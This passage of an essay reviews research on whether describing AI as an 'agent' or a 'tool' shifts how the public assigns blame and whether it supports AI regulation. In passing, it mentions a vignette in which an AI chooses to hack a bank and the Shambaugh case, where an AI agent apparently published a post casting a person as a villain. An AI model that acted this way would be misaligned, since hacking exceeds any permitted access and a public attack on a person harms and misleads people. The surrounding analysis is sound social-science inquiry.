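In a follow-up with 194 people, the warning system had no AI. Switching it on did not make it seem more responsible, which supports the idea that the AI label matters. The evidence about the driver is less clear, because the driver's rating still fell by 17 points with the ordinary system. That fall was not significant in Longin and colleagues' main analysis, but it is not obviously different from the 28-point fall with the AI system. People may blame drivers less when any working device is supposed to help them.

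People can evidently call something a tool and still hold it partly responsible. Persuading people to say "tool" instead of "agent" might therefore change their vocabulary more than their judgements.

### Metaphors and policy

Besides assigning blame, voters and legislators decide which rules to support. The best-known evidence that a metaphor can affect such views concerns crime. In 2011, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave participants a report that described crime in a fictional city as either a beast preying on the city or a virus infecting it. Roughly seven in ten readers of the beast version proposed enforcement, such as more police, compared with just over half of those who read the virus version. Very few thought the metaphor had influenced them.

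Later studies have made this result less certain. Gerard Steen and two colleagues found no effect of the metaphor in four follow-up experiments published in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had shifted since their original study, and they found an effect again after updating their materials. If a metaphor's influence depends this much on the exact questions and the year, a result about crime may not hold for AI.

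Evidence about AI metaphors is mostly descriptive. Maas collected 55 analogies for AI from writing on the subject. For *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues asked Americans for their own, gathering more than 12,000 responses over a year and sorting them into 20 main metaphors. The metaphors became warmer and more humanlike during that year. They also helped predict people's trust in AI and willingness to use it. But people who already trust AI may choose friendlier metaphors, so this doesn't show that metaphors create trust.

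*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that AI has no awareness. Its publisher, the FrameWorks Institute, advises campaigners on language and wants stronger regulation of AI. The institute reports that these definitions made people less likely to see AI as conscious or as a force taking over society. It also reports that people were less likely to think AI runs without humans when told that humans choose the data, write the programs and interpret the results.

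This seems to support tool language, but FrameWorks Institute also found a problem with it. Many people see technology as an objective tool for making life easier. When it does harm, they blame a "bad actor" who misused it, not the company that made it, so they see less need to regulate the industry. Tool language could therefore protect companies too, by directing blame at the user. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes a similar danger, that whoever is nearest to an automated system will be blamed when it fails.

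The FrameWorks Institute ran survey experiments with 7,867 American adults, which included questions about specific policies, such as letting citizens sue companies whose AI products cause harm, according to its methods supplement. But in the main document, the evidence that its recommended language leads people toward regulation comes from interviews in which participants read a message and then suggested remedies. People may think of regulation more often after such a message without being more willing to support a particular law. The institute also finished its tests in August 2024, before many people had used an AI agent.

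Very few experiments have directly tested whether calling AI an agent or a tool changes support for regulation. Petersen and Almor, Dawtry and Callan, Joo, Longin and colleagues, and Carro and Lagnado all asked about responsibility or blame, not laws. The FrameWorks Institute asked about laws, but it compared definitions of AI and messages about bias, power and justice.

Without such experiments, we could reasonably expect an effect in either direction. Agent wording might reduce support for regulating companies if people think the machine is at fault, or increase it by making AI sound dangerous. Petersen and Almor cite research in which people held radon gas more responsible for harm when it was the subject of a sentence, and in which similar wording made educational material about viruses more persuasive.

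Calling AI an "agent" or a "tool" can go with either strict or lenient policy views. Public figures' use of the words doesn't fit the fear that companies will call AI an agent to shift blame. Harari says "agents, not tools" to warn people about AI, while Ferguson says "tools" and thinks it is too early for new laws. California's AB 316 refers to AI acting autonomously, yet it is strict with defendants.

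### From stories to verdicts

All of these experiments on blame use vignettes, short invented stories that participants read and then judge. Researchers can change one detail of a vignette and hold everything else fixed, which they can't do with a real incident. But they also decide in advance what people most often argue about, which is whether the AI chose to do what it did. Carro and Lagnado's participants are told that the AI chose to hack the bank, whereas nobody outside knows whether MJ Rathbun made a comparable choice. Being told that the AI chose moved blame by dozens of points, so a company gains more from persuading people that its AI made such a choice than from what it calls the AI.

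The ratings are also hard to translate into decisions, so differences between stories mean more than the scores themselves. Participants gave Brown 49 points of blame when he had only told an AI about his political plans. Hardly any would have sent him to prison, and a court would have no reason to make him pay damages. Some may have chosen a number near the middle of the scale because they were unsure.

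Jurors hear evidence for days, listen to lawyers who describe the machine in opposite ways, and have to agree on a verdict. This might cancel out a small effect of wording. Newspaper readers get no such correction. They may also see the same phrase hundreds of times, while study participants usually read a single page. An effect too small to detect after one story could become important after years of headlines, or people could stop noticing the phrase. Joo points out that researchers would need long-term studies or more natural settings to learn how people react to real cases.

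The Shambaugh case suggests that whose account people read first affects whom they side with. The commenters who sided with the agent had generally read its post before hearing from Shambaugh. The post was a first-person complaint that cast him as the villain and gave him a motive.

A more useful experiment would give participants the same incident record, worded to describe the AI as either an agent or a tool, and separately vary whether the developer had been careful. Researchers could then ask how much the developer should pay and whether participants support a specific bill, such as one that makes developers liable without proof of carelessness. With about 340 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could detect a five-point change in how much people blame the developer, due to either the wording or the developer's care. It would also show whether the wording matters more when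 the developer's conduct is in doubt.
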